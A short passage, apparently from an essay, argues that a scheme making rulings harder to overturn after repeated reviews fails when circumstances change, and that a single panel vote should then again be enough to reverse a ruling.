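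That scheme makes rulings harder to overturn with age, as courts do, but the difficulty depends on the number of independent reviews instead of the number of people who have come to rely on the ruling. The scheme would go wrong if circumstances changed, because a ruling that was good at its fifth review may be bad by its sixth. If the panel finds that something it assumed is no longer true, as when many people who say they are worried sons turn out to be estranged husbands, the earlier reviews are little evidence that the ruling is still good, and one panel's vote should again be enough to overturn it.
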